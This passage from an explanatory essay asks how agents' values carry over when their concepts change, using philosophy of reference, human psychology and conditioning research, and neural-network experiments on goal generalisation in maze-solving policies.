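Some learned responses are even less definite, because it isn't clear that they are values at all. A man who panics when he sees a spider may treat this as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it. Or he may conclude that he dislikes spiders and arrange his life to avoid them. Everything he did before he thought about it fits both interpretations, so it is odd to call either one simply a discovery.

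### What a concept picks out

Whether the woman made a discovery depends on what her concept of the gear originally referred to. According to the description theory of reference, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name or concept refers to whatever fits the description its user has in mind. Saul Kripke argued against this theory in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He imagined someone whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In his example, an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and Gödel got hold of his manuscript. If the description theory is right, this person refers to Schmidt whenever he says "Gödel". Kripke thought this was clearly wrong. On his account, "Gödel" refers to Gödel because a chain of speakers, each of whom got the name from another, leads back to him.

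If the woman's concept of the gear works like a name, she cares about one piece of metal even if another turns out to move the piston. If it works like a description, she cares about whatever moves the piston. Finding out which gear moves the piston doesn't change her value in either case, though it may change which gear she looks after if her concept works like a description.

Kripke and Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about kinds of things. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth referred only to H₂O even then, because people used the word for anything of the same kind as the liquid around them.

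These theories can give opposite accounts of the same behaviour. Suppose an agent learns to value diamonds from a collection of gemstones, and also collects moissanite because it looks similar. It then learns chemistry and throws the moissanite away. If its concept always referred to the underlying kind in its original collection, the agent has corrected a mistake. If its concept referred to whatever is clear, hard and brilliant, moissanite always counted as diamond, and the agent has reinterpreted its value through a chemical concept it now prefers.

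Appealing to an underlying kind doesn't always settle what a term or value refers to. Putnam noted that "jade" applies to two different minerals. Pointing at an example can also leave it unclear what kind is meant, and philosophers call this the qua problem. Someone who points at a gear is also pointing at a lump of steel and at the thing that moves the piston. Reward leaves the same ambiguity, since it arrives when all three are present.

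For some values, an agent would be wrong to follow the underlying kind. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis on keeping an agent's goals fixed while its concepts change, discusses pain. People and chimpanzees can both be in pain although their brains differ. A machine that learned to relieve pain in human patients, and then tied its concept of pain to the exact state of their brains, would ignore a suffering chimpanzee. Pärnpuu suggests that behaviour and injuries could help an agent recognise pain in different bodies, but warns that behaviour can be misleading.

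Even when it is clear what a concept refers to, it may not be clear what an agent values about those things. Putnam imagined discovering that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought people should then say that cats are robots, not that there had never been any cats. If these robots feel nothing, a woman who has spent years keeping cats comfortable might reasonably stop, while her neighbour, who just likes having cats around, might carry on. Both women use "cat" for the same things and have learned the same fact. They react differently because they cared about different features of cats, and no theory of reference determines which features someone cares about.

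### The happiness of ghosts

The case is harder when a concept refers to nothing. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that people want their friends to be happy, not just seem happy. Someone who believes in ghosts might want the ghosts to really be happy too. If there are no ghosts, what should an AI do to help that person?

The difficulty is that her values concern things she never observes directly, which exist only as parts of her world model. An ideally rational person chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

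$$\mathbb{E}_M[u(X)\mid a]$$

Here $X$ stands for the unobserved things she cares about, $u$ scores them, and the average is over what her world model $M$ predicts. If the AI also uses $M$, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to $X$, which would leave the score undefined.

Asking a person to rate the results doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. She marks a world down for genocide only if she notices mass graves, probably in a picture of a news report, so the AI may learn that she prefers massacres to go unreported. People also care about things they will never be able to check. Someone might pay for her name to go on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left it off, she wouldn't have got what she wanted, even though she would never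 find out.

Some readers didn't see why the ghosts were a problem, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. Abram Demski made the example harder to dismiss in a follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, by imagining people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by saying that these things please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they stop believing in ghosts, they could keep the same values without the justification. They could give up everything they had justified that way and keep only what was left, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could try to separate the values they would have had anyway from those the belief had distorted. Another possibility, raised in discussion, is to honour the ancestors in a more abstract sense, without supposing they are still around.

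Under the test of old cases, a person who stays honest has kept her verdicts on lying and changed only her reasons. If she used to leave food out for her grandmother's ghost but no longer believes in ghosts, that part of her value lapses unless she reinterprets it, for example as a way of remembering her grandmother. A single discovery can therefore affect parts of a way of life differently.

Demski objects to having an AI predict how these people would react to the news and act on that prediction, because they might not trust their own reaction. They may want to think carefully about which changes would be good, and need philosophical help to do so. An AI that acted on their first response would be making a choice that belongs to them.

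Not every goal is worth reinterpreting. In Pärnpuu's example, an owner tells a system to find his sister, but he doesn't have one. If the request serves no further purpose, the system can drop it.

"Depression" is probably harder to translate into an AI's concepts than "friend" but easier than "ghost". People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but according to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled each problem separately might have no concept of depression at all, and it shouldn't respond by trying to convince people that depression is cured. Demski doubts that a good translation will always exist. He would prefer the AI to use models that people would trust to track depression better than they can themselves, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. Wentworth is more hopeful about finding a general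 method for matching concepts, as long as the method reports an error when a concept like "ghost" has no match.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested a way to avoid the crisis. The agent would define its values in a permanent, fairly loose vocabulary, and every theory it considered would come with a map back into that vocabulary. It would never have to choose a successor for an old concept. But it could consider only theories that fit the vocabulary, so whoever wrote the vocabulary would have made many of the choices in advance.

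### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky advises someone in this position to keep the value if possible. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he founded, he imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm even where they can't feel it. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People picture bouncing particles, feel nothing, and are tempted to conclude that warmth was never real. Yudkowsky answers that the warmth is still there and is made of moving particles. His default rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X, so anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter would still prefer it.

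In shard theory's terms, the picture of moving particles is outside the value's activation context. Yudkowsky thinks people's emotions respond automatically only to innate concepts. To remedy this, he suggests deliberately building a habit of imagining warmth whenever one imagines fast-moving particles. An AI that could edit itself might attach the value to the new concept directly.

The rule is advice about what to value, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds follow it automatically. Arbital's entry compares an agent that has erased its concern for warmth with one that now values moving particles. Both are consistent and neither wants to become the other, so an agent that is still confused can't choose between them by consistency alone. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. He also suggests imagining having known the truth from childhood,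 without anyone saying it was a reason to despair. Such a person would probably value warmth without being troubled by the truth.

Heat is an easy case because physics connects the old concept to the new one. Pärnpuu calls a statement that links two theories in this way a "bridge law", a term from philosophy. Without such a law, Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in thinking that neither logic nor more data will be enough, and that the agent will have to understand the theories behind its concepts. The agent may also find that it had grouped different things together. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, Yudkowsky's default would be to keep valuing both, but learning how different they are might give people a reason to value only one.

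Sometimes the mistake is in a theory that the agent built on top of a feeling. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense to go back to the original feeling of warmth and attach that to moving particles, which he calls "rewind and rescue". Arbital introduces a related idea, extrapolated volition (what someone would want if they knew all the facts), with the example of a woman who asks for orange juice when there isn't any. Whether to bring her lemonade depends on whether she wanted something like orange juice or just something to drink, and people have to ask themselves the same kind of question about caloric.

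The same choices arise for someone who believes goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. She could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or return to the moral feelings she had before adopting the theory. Yudkowsky thinks the last option will appeal to most people, though each is internally consistent.

Returning to the basic feelings behind a theory is less attractive when the theory didn't come from a factual mistake. Arbital's entry describes Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that property is made of atoms, including those her body constantly exchanges with the air. She could build a new theory from her basic feelings about ownership and deserving a reward. But she didn't reach her current theory through a false belief, so she may prefer to keep all of it and say that people can own a changing collection of atoms.

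These approaches give different results when a good principle has a mistaken origin. Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about the soul seem to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. Someone who stops believing in souls and goes back to the feelings she was born with might lose the principle that all thinking beings have rights. If she instead keeps every principle she has reasoned her way to, she may also keep some bad ones. For the sake of argument, Yudkowsky sets out the case that most explicit moral theories in the world today are incoherent, evil or both.

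He doesn't say where to draw the line. He considers letting one person look at what each rule would lead to and reject any that horrified them, but he also gives an objection. Ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future that cared little for a glorious death in battle, and would then have chosen the rule that people today think is wrong.

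## What happens to animals' and people's values when their picture of the world changes?

Yudkowsky's rules are advice about what people should do when their concepts change, but both sides of the argument over shard theory appeal to what people actually do. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner lists among the puzzles of human value that people "usually navigate ontological shifts properly". Genes can't simply attach a value to the right concept, because they contain no description of the world model that a brain will learn. Turner therefore recommends studying people. Some people care about diamonds or dogs, so some process must tie values to such things, and researchers could find out how it works.

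One reader knew of nobody who values diamonds for their chemical makeup, and thought buyers mostly want a scarce symbol of wealth. If so, people's love of diamonds doesn't show that valuing a chemical kind can survive a new understanding of chemistry, because people never valued diamonds as a chemical kind.

Pope suggests that people cope so well because a learner never has just one ontology. It has many and uses different ones in different situations, so its values have had to carry over from one description to another long before it learns about cells. He adds that people seldom think of their friends as piles of cells anyway, since there is usually no point. But this second remark weakens the first, because if people don't use the new concepts when they decide how to treat their friends, their values haven't had to carry over to those concepts.

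### A robot that collects spare change

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the philosophy of AI, made that argument ten years before shard theory. He imagines a robot that finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, school physics and a crude psychology of people and pets, and its utility function scores arrangements of those objects. A prankster then upgrades the world model to modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead. In the terms used here, the robot's value lapses, although the coins are still there.

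Wei Dai thinks people's values also need a particular kind of input. People divide the world into themselves, other people and dumb matter, and they treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Someone whose world model has an object marked "self" can easily be selfish, but an AI that modelled only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was.

People who learn physics can still act on their values. Wei Dai's explanation is that they mostly keep their everyday model of the world, with their values defined on it, and add a few rules for using physics in limited circumstances, rather than translating their values into the terms of physics. For example, a man with a headache may know enough chemistry to choose between two tablets, but he never has to decide which movements of particles count as his headache.

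Wei Dai calls this arrangement clever but doubts it would work in a future where minds have a huge number of copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally in a world where people can copy their minds into computers. If one voter makes a thousand copies of herself, the everyday concept of a person doesn't determine whether she has one vote or a thousand.

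Another commenter thought the everyday model was less of an evasion than it sounds. The physical world produces a person's everyday picture of it through the senses and the brain, and that picture then produces a value judgment. Together, the two steps take in the physical world and return a judgment, so the person's values were about the physical world all along. Perception thus serves as a translation map like de Blanc's. This map works for a headache, but it gives no reliable answer about things that people can't perceive or that their brains would misdescribe, and a mind running as many copies is probably one of those.

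If Wei Dai is right, someone who has studied physics and still loves her children is an example of extension only in a weak sense. She keeps her old verdicts because she keeps her old concepts. Keeping an old concept beside the new ones does preserve a value exactly, so the patch is a real method and not just a failure to notice the problem. But we can't infer from it what would happen to a mind that gave up the old concepts.

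### Do physics students change their values?

The same question came up in a 2026 forum exchange under an essay arguing that a very intelligent agent would struggle to keep a goal as narrow as making paperclips through large changes in its ontology. One commenter said that people keep their goals through such changes very easily. Physics undergraduates don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics.

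Another commenter replied that the effect depends on the change. Ceasing to believe in an all-powerful, all-good creator can alter a person's goals a great deal, and so might a new idea of what "I" refers to. Learning that solid objects are really interacting forces seems less likely to. The first commenter objected that this understated how much quantum mechanics changes our picture of the world. On the interpretation given in the exchange, physics describes a branching tree of histories with different weights, rather than a single history. A student who accepts this still goes to the same parties as before, despite a very large change in their view of what exists.

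The essay's author thought that greater intelligence changes an agent's ontology, which in turn changes its goals, and that a college course doesn't make anyone much more intelligent. The commenter replied that if students can change their ontology and keep their goals, then the change in ontology isn't what changes goals, and greater intelligence must affect goals in some other way.

Students who learn quantum mechanics and keep their values are a good counterexample to the claim that any large change in ontology disturbs values. But they are weak evidence that values translate well, because almost nobody uses quantum mechanics to choose a partner or a painting. A better test would change concepts people use to make choices, such as God, the self or animals.

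### Is losing faith a severe case?

Loss of faith in God was the usual example of a human ontological crisis. Wei Dai doubted that it was one, or at least that it was severe. A believer's picture of the world contains gods, herself, other people and inanimate matter. When she stops believing, she removes only the gods, which is a small change compared with replacing all of these with particles.

A small change in what someone believes exists can cause a large change in what they do. One commenter imagined a person who cares first about not displeasing God and considers everything else only to break ties. Nearly every choice slightly changes the chance of displeasing God, so ties are rare and her other preferences almost never affect what she does. If she stops believing in God, she has to base every choice on those other preferences, which she may have had little practice using.

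Another commenter thought it much harder to learn that something isn't real than to learn that it isn't fundamental. A value for warmth can attach to moving particles, but a god who doesn't exist can't be reduced to anything that a value could attach to. On this view Wei Dai's comparison is backwards, because physics describes people and tables differently without showing that they don't exist.

A few commenters in the discussion described their own experiences. One had been depressed for about two weeks before realising that they had just lost the belief that the universe has a meaning from their world model. They eventually concluded that they care about things because their genes and brain happen to work that way, and said they were happier than before. That sounds like extension with a new justification, but it is one person's account, from someone who recovered and chose to write about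 it.

One of two attempts at a general explanation is that values and concepts develop together in childhood, while people are still adapting to their surroundings. Later, both become harder to change, so adults add patches where children would form new values. This would explain some of the conflict between generations. A reply pointed out that adults who move far away or change jobs often stop thinking about their old circle soon afterwards and start to care about a new one, which suggests at least some values stay flexible.

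The second is that people's deepest values are for feelings, such as being loved, safe or competent, which the brain computes from patterns in experience. A new theory of the world rarely changes how the brain computes them, so most crises wouldn't affect the deepest values. But this doesn't fit well with Wentworth's observation that people want their friends to be happy, not just seem happy. If it were true, the survival of human values would be little help to anyone who wanted an agent to value diamonds rather than the feeling of having them.

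### Fear that returns in another room

Nobody recorded these people's verdicts before the change, so their stories can't show whether a value has gone or has only become inactive. Conditioning experiments can show this, though for much simpler responses. A rat that has been shocked after a tone will freeze when it hears the tone again. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, a procedure called extinction, the rat gradually stops freezing.

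Extinction doesn't erase the fear. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes *renewal*, in which the fear comes back when the animal hears the tone outside the context where extinction took place. "Context" here means the background of a session, such as the size of the chamber, its smell and the spacing of the bars on its floor.

The effect also occurs with rewards. *SSCC TD*, which presents a computer model of conditioning, describes an experiment by Bouton and Peck. Two groups of animals heard a tone paired with food 40 times in chamber A, while a control group received the same tones and food but never together. One of the first two groups then heard the tone 28 times without food in chamber A, and the other did so in chamber B. The animals that had gone through this extinction training in B responded to the tone again when they returned to A.

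Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, concludes from many such studies that extinction teaches an animal to hold back a response in a particular context but leaves the original learning in place. People show renewal too. In *Correlations between psychological tests and physiological responses during fear conditioning and renewal*, volunteers returned a day after extinction. Their reaction to the cue they had learned to fear fell to its baseline by the fifth trial in the extinction context, but in the original context it stayed above their reaction to a safe cue on every trial.

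An extinguished response returns after some changes of place but not others. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020) reports experiments in which rats learned to expect alcohol or sugar. Going back to the original chamber after extinction elsewhere reliably restored the response, while moving to a third, unfamiliar chamber restored it in only some rats. When training and extinction had both taken place in one chamber, moving to another didn't restore the response, and it suppressed responding in the rats trained with alcohol. So returning to the original surroundings seems to matter more than leaving the place of extinction. *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding* reports that changing the context after people have learned a fear alters their reactions even before extinction is complete, so some of what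 looks like renewal may be a more general effect of changing context.

Renewal involves a change of context, not an ontology shift, because a rat that moves from one chamber to another needs no new concept of a tone. By the test of old cases, the closest outcome is fragmentation, since the animal responds to the same tone in one chamber but not in the other, and the old response returns in the right surroundings. Even fragmentation fits only loosely, because extinction changes the animal's factual beliefs and its rewards, which the test is meant to hold fixed. A rat that ignores the tone in chamber B may value food as much as ever and have correctly learned that tones don't bring any there.

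Bouton doesn't connect this work with shard theory, but *shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), a review of the theory in the light of psychology and neuroscience, finds that shards resemble conditioned responses in how much they depend on context. It argues, though, that conditioning is only a part of human learning. People can also deliberately direct their attention, connect experiences from different settings, and refuse juice because it belongs to a colleague. The review also suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from other people rather than from their own rewards. Ontology shifts usually reach people the same way, through lessons, books and arguments. These are the cases that matter most here, and results about rats and tones may be least informative about them.

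### When does an animal conclude that the situation is new?

A rat can recover its fear without changing chambers. Waiting a month is often enough, and so is a single shock without a tone. Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and others explain this by supposing that animals sort their experiences by hidden causes. In these *latent-cause models*, the animal has to infer its categories of situation, so the experiments more closely resemble a change in the world model.

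In the model, the animal hears a tone and either gets a shock or doesn't. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each cause it knows about, or a new one, is to have produced that outcome. In the version for mice in *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (2025), each cause has its own weights for how strongly the tone and the surroundings each predict a shock. The animal then adjusts mainly the weights of the causes it thinks produced the outcome.

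Some made-up numbers show why this protects the old fear. Suppose a rat has learned that tones bring shocks, and hears its first tone without one. It starts out 90% confident that the old cause is still at work, and under that cause a tone without a shock has a probability of only 0.05. It gives 10% to a new cause. It knows nothing about a new cause, so a shock and no shock are equally likely under it. Its confidence in a new cause becomes

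$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{no shock})=\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.53$$

A second tone without a shock raises this to about 0.92. From then on, the rat attributes the absence of shock almost entirely to the new cause, so the old cause's weights hardly change. The fear remains and returns whenever something, such as an unexpected shock, makes the old cause seem likely again.

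Now suppose that shocks have gradually become rarer, and the rat has already learned that under the old cause, 40% of tones come without a shock. Replacing 0.05 with 0.4 in the formula lowers the probability of a new cause to about 0.12. The rat keeps attributing tones without shocks to the old cause, and each one weakens the old fear a bit more.

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. Rats heard three tones paired with shocks, then 24 more tones in the same box the next day. One group received no shocks that second day. A gradual group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps between shocks grew. A reverse group received them with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps shrank. No group received shocks with the last nine tones. One experiment, with 47 rats, tested them again 30 days later. Another,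 with 32 rats, gave them two shocks without a tone and tested them the next day. The table shows the share of each tone that the rats spent frozen.

| Schedule | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (second experiment) | After the two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The gradual and reverse groups had the same number of shocks, so the order must have made the difference. The effect is large in the second experiment and small in the first. In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed a rat included by mistake in the first experiment's data, and found that freezing had risen in both groups on the day after extinction. The main result held up. But if gradual extinction had weakened the old fear, it is odd that some of it came back overnight and was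 gone a month later.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, instead weakened the shock gradually. They halved it each day, from 0.8 milliamps in training to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and then played the tone alone. Two weeks later these rats froze less than rats that had gone straight from training to tones without shocks. In a second experiment the difference at two weeks was not significant, but it became significant after a reminder shock. Each group had only eight rats. In a further experiment, the same weak shocks didn't help when they came in a scrambled order. The benefit also disappeared in a different context or after a delay, which fits the idea that the animal must see extinction as a continuation of training.

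The evidence from people is much weaker. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, used Gershman's schedules on 108 people, who saw pictures of a fish and a bird and got a mild shock after one of them. Only the group without shocks in the second phase lost its reaction to the picture, so there was no way to tell whether gradual extinction made the loss more lasting. Wang and colleagues suspect that people in the other groups noticed the pattern of shocks. Among the earlier studies they review, three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 107, 157 and 75 people, found no advantage for gradual extinction. Van den Akker and colleagues, also covered in the review, used chocolate mousse as a reward. Gradual extinction slowed people down in learning to expect the mousse again, but it did not change how much the cue made them want it or how much they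 salivated.

That last result is a reason for caution about this whole line of work, because the experiments mostly measure what an animal expects, and its expectations can change while its desires stay the same. With that caveat, ordinary extinction is a small ontology shift under the latent-cause account. The animal splits one category of situation into two, and the old response stays attached to only one of them, which is fragmentation. In gradual extinction, the animal keeps its original category and learns something new about it, so none of the four outcomes applies.

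Neither Gershman's group nor Kennedy's discusses shards. If learned values behave like these fears, though, a sudden discovery may leave an old value intact but inactive, able to return when the old picture of the world seems right again. A slow series of small surprises sounds safer, but it may change the value itself. No study has tested this with anything as complex as friendship or faith.

Sudden extinction can sometimes change the old memory too. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) describes experiments in which a single reminder of the feared cue, 10 to 60 minutes before extinction, led to a lasting loss of fear, still evident in people a year later. The effect disappeared when the reminder came six hours before extinction. Other groups have repeated the result in rodents and people, but researchers still dispute how general it is.

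### When the route changes but the prize doesn't

Learned preferences can also go out of date when the structure of a task changes. Momennejad and colleagues examined this in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). People learned two chains of states that ended in different rewards. State 1 led to 3 and then 5, while state 2 led to 4 and then 6. For example, if state 5 is worth 10 and state 6 is worth 1, starting in state 1 is better.

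In a second phase, people started from the middle states and never saw states 1 and 2. In one condition, the rewards at the end swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed the same, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 led to state 5. In both conditions, anyone who combined what they learned in the two phases would now prefer to start in state 2.

Whether a learner works this out depends on what it has stored. A learner that keeps only an estimate of future reward for each action in each state, as in Q-learning, will go on preferring state 1 in both conditions, because it hasn't been back there to update its estimates. A learner that plans each time with a full model of the task will switch in both. The *successor representation* is in between. It stores how often each state $s$ tends to lead to each later state $s'$, written $M(s,s')$, and keeps the rewards $R$ separately:

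$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Before the change, $V(1)$ is 10 and $V(2)$ is 1, counting each end state once and ignoring discounting. If the rewards swap, the learner updates $R$, and the values of the starting states swap at once. If the routes cross, it learns that state 3 leads to state 6. But it has stored separately that state 1 leads to state 5, and it hasn't returned to state 1 to correct this, so it still values state 1 at 10 and prefers the wrong start.

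People changed their preferences more readily when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had crossed. They still adjusted somewhat to the new routes, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with planning. A second experiment, in which people chose their own moves, had similar results. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) later tracked the balance between stored predictions and planning from trial to trial. The balance varied between individuals, and people relied less on stored predictions when the future was harder to predict.

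People in these experiments learned new facts about familiar states, but their concepts didn't change. They valued money throughout, so their preference for state 1 was out of date rather than fragmented. The result is still relevant because it shows that a stored preference can update more slowly when people learn how things are connected than when they learn what is good. Someone who stops believing that prayer reaches anybody has also changed her view of how things are connected. She may feel uneasy about missing her prayers long after she has stopped expecting anything from them, and an observer could easily mistake the unease for a surviving value. This comparison goes beyond what Momennejad and colleagues claim.

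### What remains after leaving a religion

In *Religious Residue* (2021), Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who were religious, people who used to be and people who never had been, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and New Zealand. The first study had about 3,000 participants. On a range of measures of thought, feeling and behaviour, those who had left religion tended to fall between the other two groups. The researchers call this pattern religious residue. A related paper, *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), reported both residue and decay in people's moral outlook, so what remains may fade.

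Of these studies, this one is closest to the case of Masha, who gave up Judaism but still plans her lunch around meat and dairy. It also suggests that it is unusual for people's values to collapse completely after they leave a religion. If someone still gives to charity but no longer thinks God requires it, her value has extended. If she now thinks there is no God, her wish to please God has lapsed, unless she reinterprets it as a wish to be good.

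Group averages can't show how often each of these happened. Suppose religious people score 8 on some measure of helpfulness, people who never had a religion score 4, and people who left score 6. Those who left may each have kept half of the extra helpfulness, or half of them may have kept all of it and the other half none. They may also have scored 6 while they still went to church, and left because their commitment was weak. Following the same people over time helps with the last possibility, but telling the first two apart requires looking at individuals.

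Leaving a religion is not always an ontology shift either. Van Tongeren and colleagues sorted people by whether they identified as religious, but someone can stop calling herself a Catholic, over a scandal for instance, and still believe in God. Her world model hasn't lost anything, so it wouldn't be surprising if her values survived. The studies probably mix people like her with others who did lose a central concept, and the residue among those others could be smaller than the average suggests.

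### When an animal becomes food

An experimenter can change how people categorise an animal in a minute, whereas leaving a religion takes years. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) did this by having participants read about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. The descriptions varied in whether local people counted the animal as food, whether it was killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Participants then rated how much it could suffer and how much moral concern it deserved.

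Calling the animal food was enough to lower both ratings, while killing and human responsibility were not. The analysis suggested that people cared less about an animal labelled as food because they thought it could suffer less.

The study shows that the category people use for a new case affects how they judge it. This is what one would expect if people extend their values to new cases by similarity, and the label changes what the animal seems similar to. The result resembles reinterpretation, in which a value that depended on the category "animal" comes to depend on "food", but the study doesn't show anyone reversing an earlier judgment. Few participants can have had an opinion about tree kangaroos beforehand, and different people read the different descriptions.

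*Don't Mind Meat?* by Bastian and colleagues (2012) comes nearer to a before-and-after test. Meat-eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep, one described as spending its days grazing and the other as bound for the abattoir and the supermarket. The same people rated an animal's mind lower when they had just read that it would become meat. They came to the study with views about cows and sheep, but it gave them no new concept, because meat-eaters already know that farmers raise both animals for food. The description only reminded them of this, and a reminder changes the context rather than the ontology. On that reading, concern for animals fragments by context and is weaker when "food" is the active concept.

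Neither study shows whether the value itself changed. Someone who cares about anything that can suffer could keep that value while persuading herself of a convenient new belief, that cows can't suffer much. To find out, an experimenter could tell participants how much pain each animal feels and then test whether labeling an animal "food" still reduces their concern for it. If it did, people would be using the label to decide which animals deserve concern, and not only to guess how much they suffer.

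## What do experiments on neural networks show?

Researchers can copy a neural network, control what each copy learns next and look inside every copy. This lets them isolate the effect of a new concept better than they could in a person, where they can't be sure that nothing else has changed.

To test directly what happens to a learned value, researchers would first train a network to pursue something, such as diamonds, and record its choices on a set of cases. Then they would change its world model, for example by teaching it chemistry, without rewarding or correcting any choice it makes about diamonds. Finally, they would give it the same cases again, along with new ones such as moissanite and diamond-coated drill bits.

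Experimenters would also have to show that the network had acquired the new concept, perhaps by asking it to sort stones that it couldn't tell apart before. They would need a control copy trained for just as long on something irrelevant, because any further training changes a network's weights and might alter the value by accident. A network doesn't store its values separately, so an update that improves its predictions can also change its choices.

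No published study appears to have done all of this. The experiment that added new cities to trained networks changed a world model, but the networks hadn't been trained to have a value that the change could affect. Most other experiments train a network's behaviour further while leaving its concepts mostly unchanged.

### Cheese or corner?

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, a team that Turner supervised. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and headed for the corner in others.

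In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, Mini and colleagues found that the network's choice depended on the maze. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on the cheese's distance from the corner, its straight-line distance from the fork, and its walking distance from the fork was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the network more than cheese that was as far to walk but further away in the image. This fits shard theory's picture of a baby who reaches for juice when she sees it, though the three distances failed to predict nearly 18% of the choices.

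The team also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze, and 11 of them marked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the network to an empty spot. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

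Some edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the pattern of activity that cheese produces made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

This result is closest to fragmentation among the four outcomes, because one apparent value turned out to be two that could conflict. But only the position of the cheese had changed, and the network had no new concepts. The case is therefore more like the toddler who meets her first green apple, and the two pulls may have been separate all along. The edits suggest how reinterpretation could happen inside a network, because the network often followed the cheese signal to places without cheese. If further learning made that signal respond to something else, the network would presumably pursue the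 new thing.

### How an old goal affects a new one

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used similar mazes to study what happens to a learned value after further training. They trained networks to reach one object, such as a blue diamond, and then trained most of them again on a different object, such as a red cross. Each of the resulting 108 networks then had to choose between every possible pair of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that the networks had never seen.

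The training did not determine how the networks should choose between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which one a network would favour in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate the scores. Old values also persisted. A network that had learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamond shapes.

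When the two goals shared a feature, the old value grew stronger and limited the new one. A network that learned to seek one red object and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses, than a network trained only on the red cross. Turner's argument that reward keeps crediting the old concept predicts this pattern.

Brown and Young explain it with a model similar to the earlier example of "diamond" and "carbon lattice", in which an object's value is the sum of the weights on its colour and shape. Suppose that training on a goal brings its value to 1, and that the network learns colours and shapes equally easily. Training on a red diamond then raises the weights on "red" and "diamond" from 0 to 0.5 each. The red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.25 to each of its weights. This leaves "red" at 0.75, "cross"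 at 0.25 and "diamond" still at 0.5. In this simplified version, the red diamond is now worth 1.25 and the red cross only 1, so the network would still prefer its old goal. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, since shape usually counted for more than colour.

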